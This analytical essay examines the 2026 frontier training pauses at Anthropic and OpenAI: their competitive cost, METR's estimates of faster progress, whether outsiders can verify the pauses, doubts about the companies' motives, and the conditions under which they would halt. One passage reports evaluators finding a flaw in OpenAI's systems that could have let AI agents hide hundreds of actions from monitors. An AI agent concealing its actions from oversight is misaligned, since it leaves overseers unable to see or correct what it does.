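One reason to take the pauses seriously is that the companies had something to lose. Anthropic was about to go public, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to do the same. Neither wanted customers to leave for a more capable competitor. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei also says that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

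More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested the summer pauses were a success for the letter, but wished the companies would act before an accident next time. Frontier researchers are hard to replace, so companies have a financial reason to listen to them. However, the attacks in July could be enough to explain the pauses.

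The pauses still look small compared with how fast the companies are moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic stopped for six weeks of a year and worked at twice the old speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. Even at 1.3 times the old speed, it would make about 60 weeks' worth.

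Those figures overstate the loss from the delay, because research continued during it. They may also overstate the gain in speed, because ordinary work is often less well specified than METR's tasks. But on any of METR's estimates, Anthropic was moving faster in 2026 than in 2025, even after subtracting the delay.

The 14-day wait is an even smaller interruption. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months and could do no useful capabilities research without it, two weeks of waiting would make each cycle about 15% longer. Anthropic's researchers can carry on with the previous model, so the true effect must be smaller. The wait also restricts the use of AI to improve AI. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

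### Whether anyone could check

A developer that pauses its own work usually chooses the start date, the end date and what counts as pausing. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, someone relying on the company's announcements could have thought the pause was still in force.

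The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough. It accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its complaint about the 14-day wait is harder to answer, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic can draw the line between safety and capabilities work wherever it likes. The company has also not committed to publishing a record of how it uses the new model.

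A delay may also mean very little because it would have happened anyway. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it normally would. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose such a blatant pretence. That reply is reasonable if Anthropic lied about the delay, but less so if the delay was real and happened to be convenient.

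Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them much the same access as employees, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access has fallen short, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

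Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer pauses a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Competitors would have to agree to that. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, so a company that wants to slow down may have to do it alone and on its own terms.

### Whether the warnings are self-serving

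Amodei's critics also doubt his motives. Tech Trenches argues that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came around the time of a product launch or a financial event, but admits it can't prove that anyone planned the timing.

The dates are weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that autumn. Tech Trenches lists a model release on 22 September, the prospectus on 26 October, more releases on 9 November and the share listing on 19 November. About four-fifths of the days between 22 September and 19 November fell within eleven days of one of these events, so a warning issued on a random day would probably have looked suspicious too.

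A draft bill gives the critics better evidence. Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting it privately in Congress. The bill would have let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws, while the proposal in Amodei's November essay would leave states free to go further in most areas. Soon after the report, an Anthropic policy employee said the company would revise that part of the bill. Still, the company had asked legislators for much weaker restrictions than its chief executive was about to propose in public.

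### Why none of them stopped

Although Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar promise on the same day, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

At least one company has promised to halt, but it is hard to know what would trigger a halt. thezvi complains that Amodei explains neither why he thinks AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every developer took part. OpenAI's statement sets no measurable threshold, according to Tech Trenches.

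RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends carrying on. Suppose Anthropic believes that very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, however much Anthropic feared the 20% chance of its own AI going badly.

But every developer can reason the same way. If OpenAI also gives itself an 80% chance of a good outcome and Anthropic a 60% chance, at least one of them is wrong, but neither will stop. Both should still accept a joint halt if they think it would raise the chance of a good outcome above 80%. So their refusal to stop alone is poor evidence of whether they would stop under an agreement that also bound their competitors.

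Developers' own pauses are better evidence of what they will do without a government restriction than of what a restriction would achieve. Each training pause so far has been shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American developers, as one would expect from Anthropic's February policy. Amodei says he will extend the current delay if he is not satisfied with the progress on safety by January. If Anthropic kept waiting until a competitor had clearly overtaken it, that would be the first strong evidence that a frontier developer will give up its competitive position for safety.
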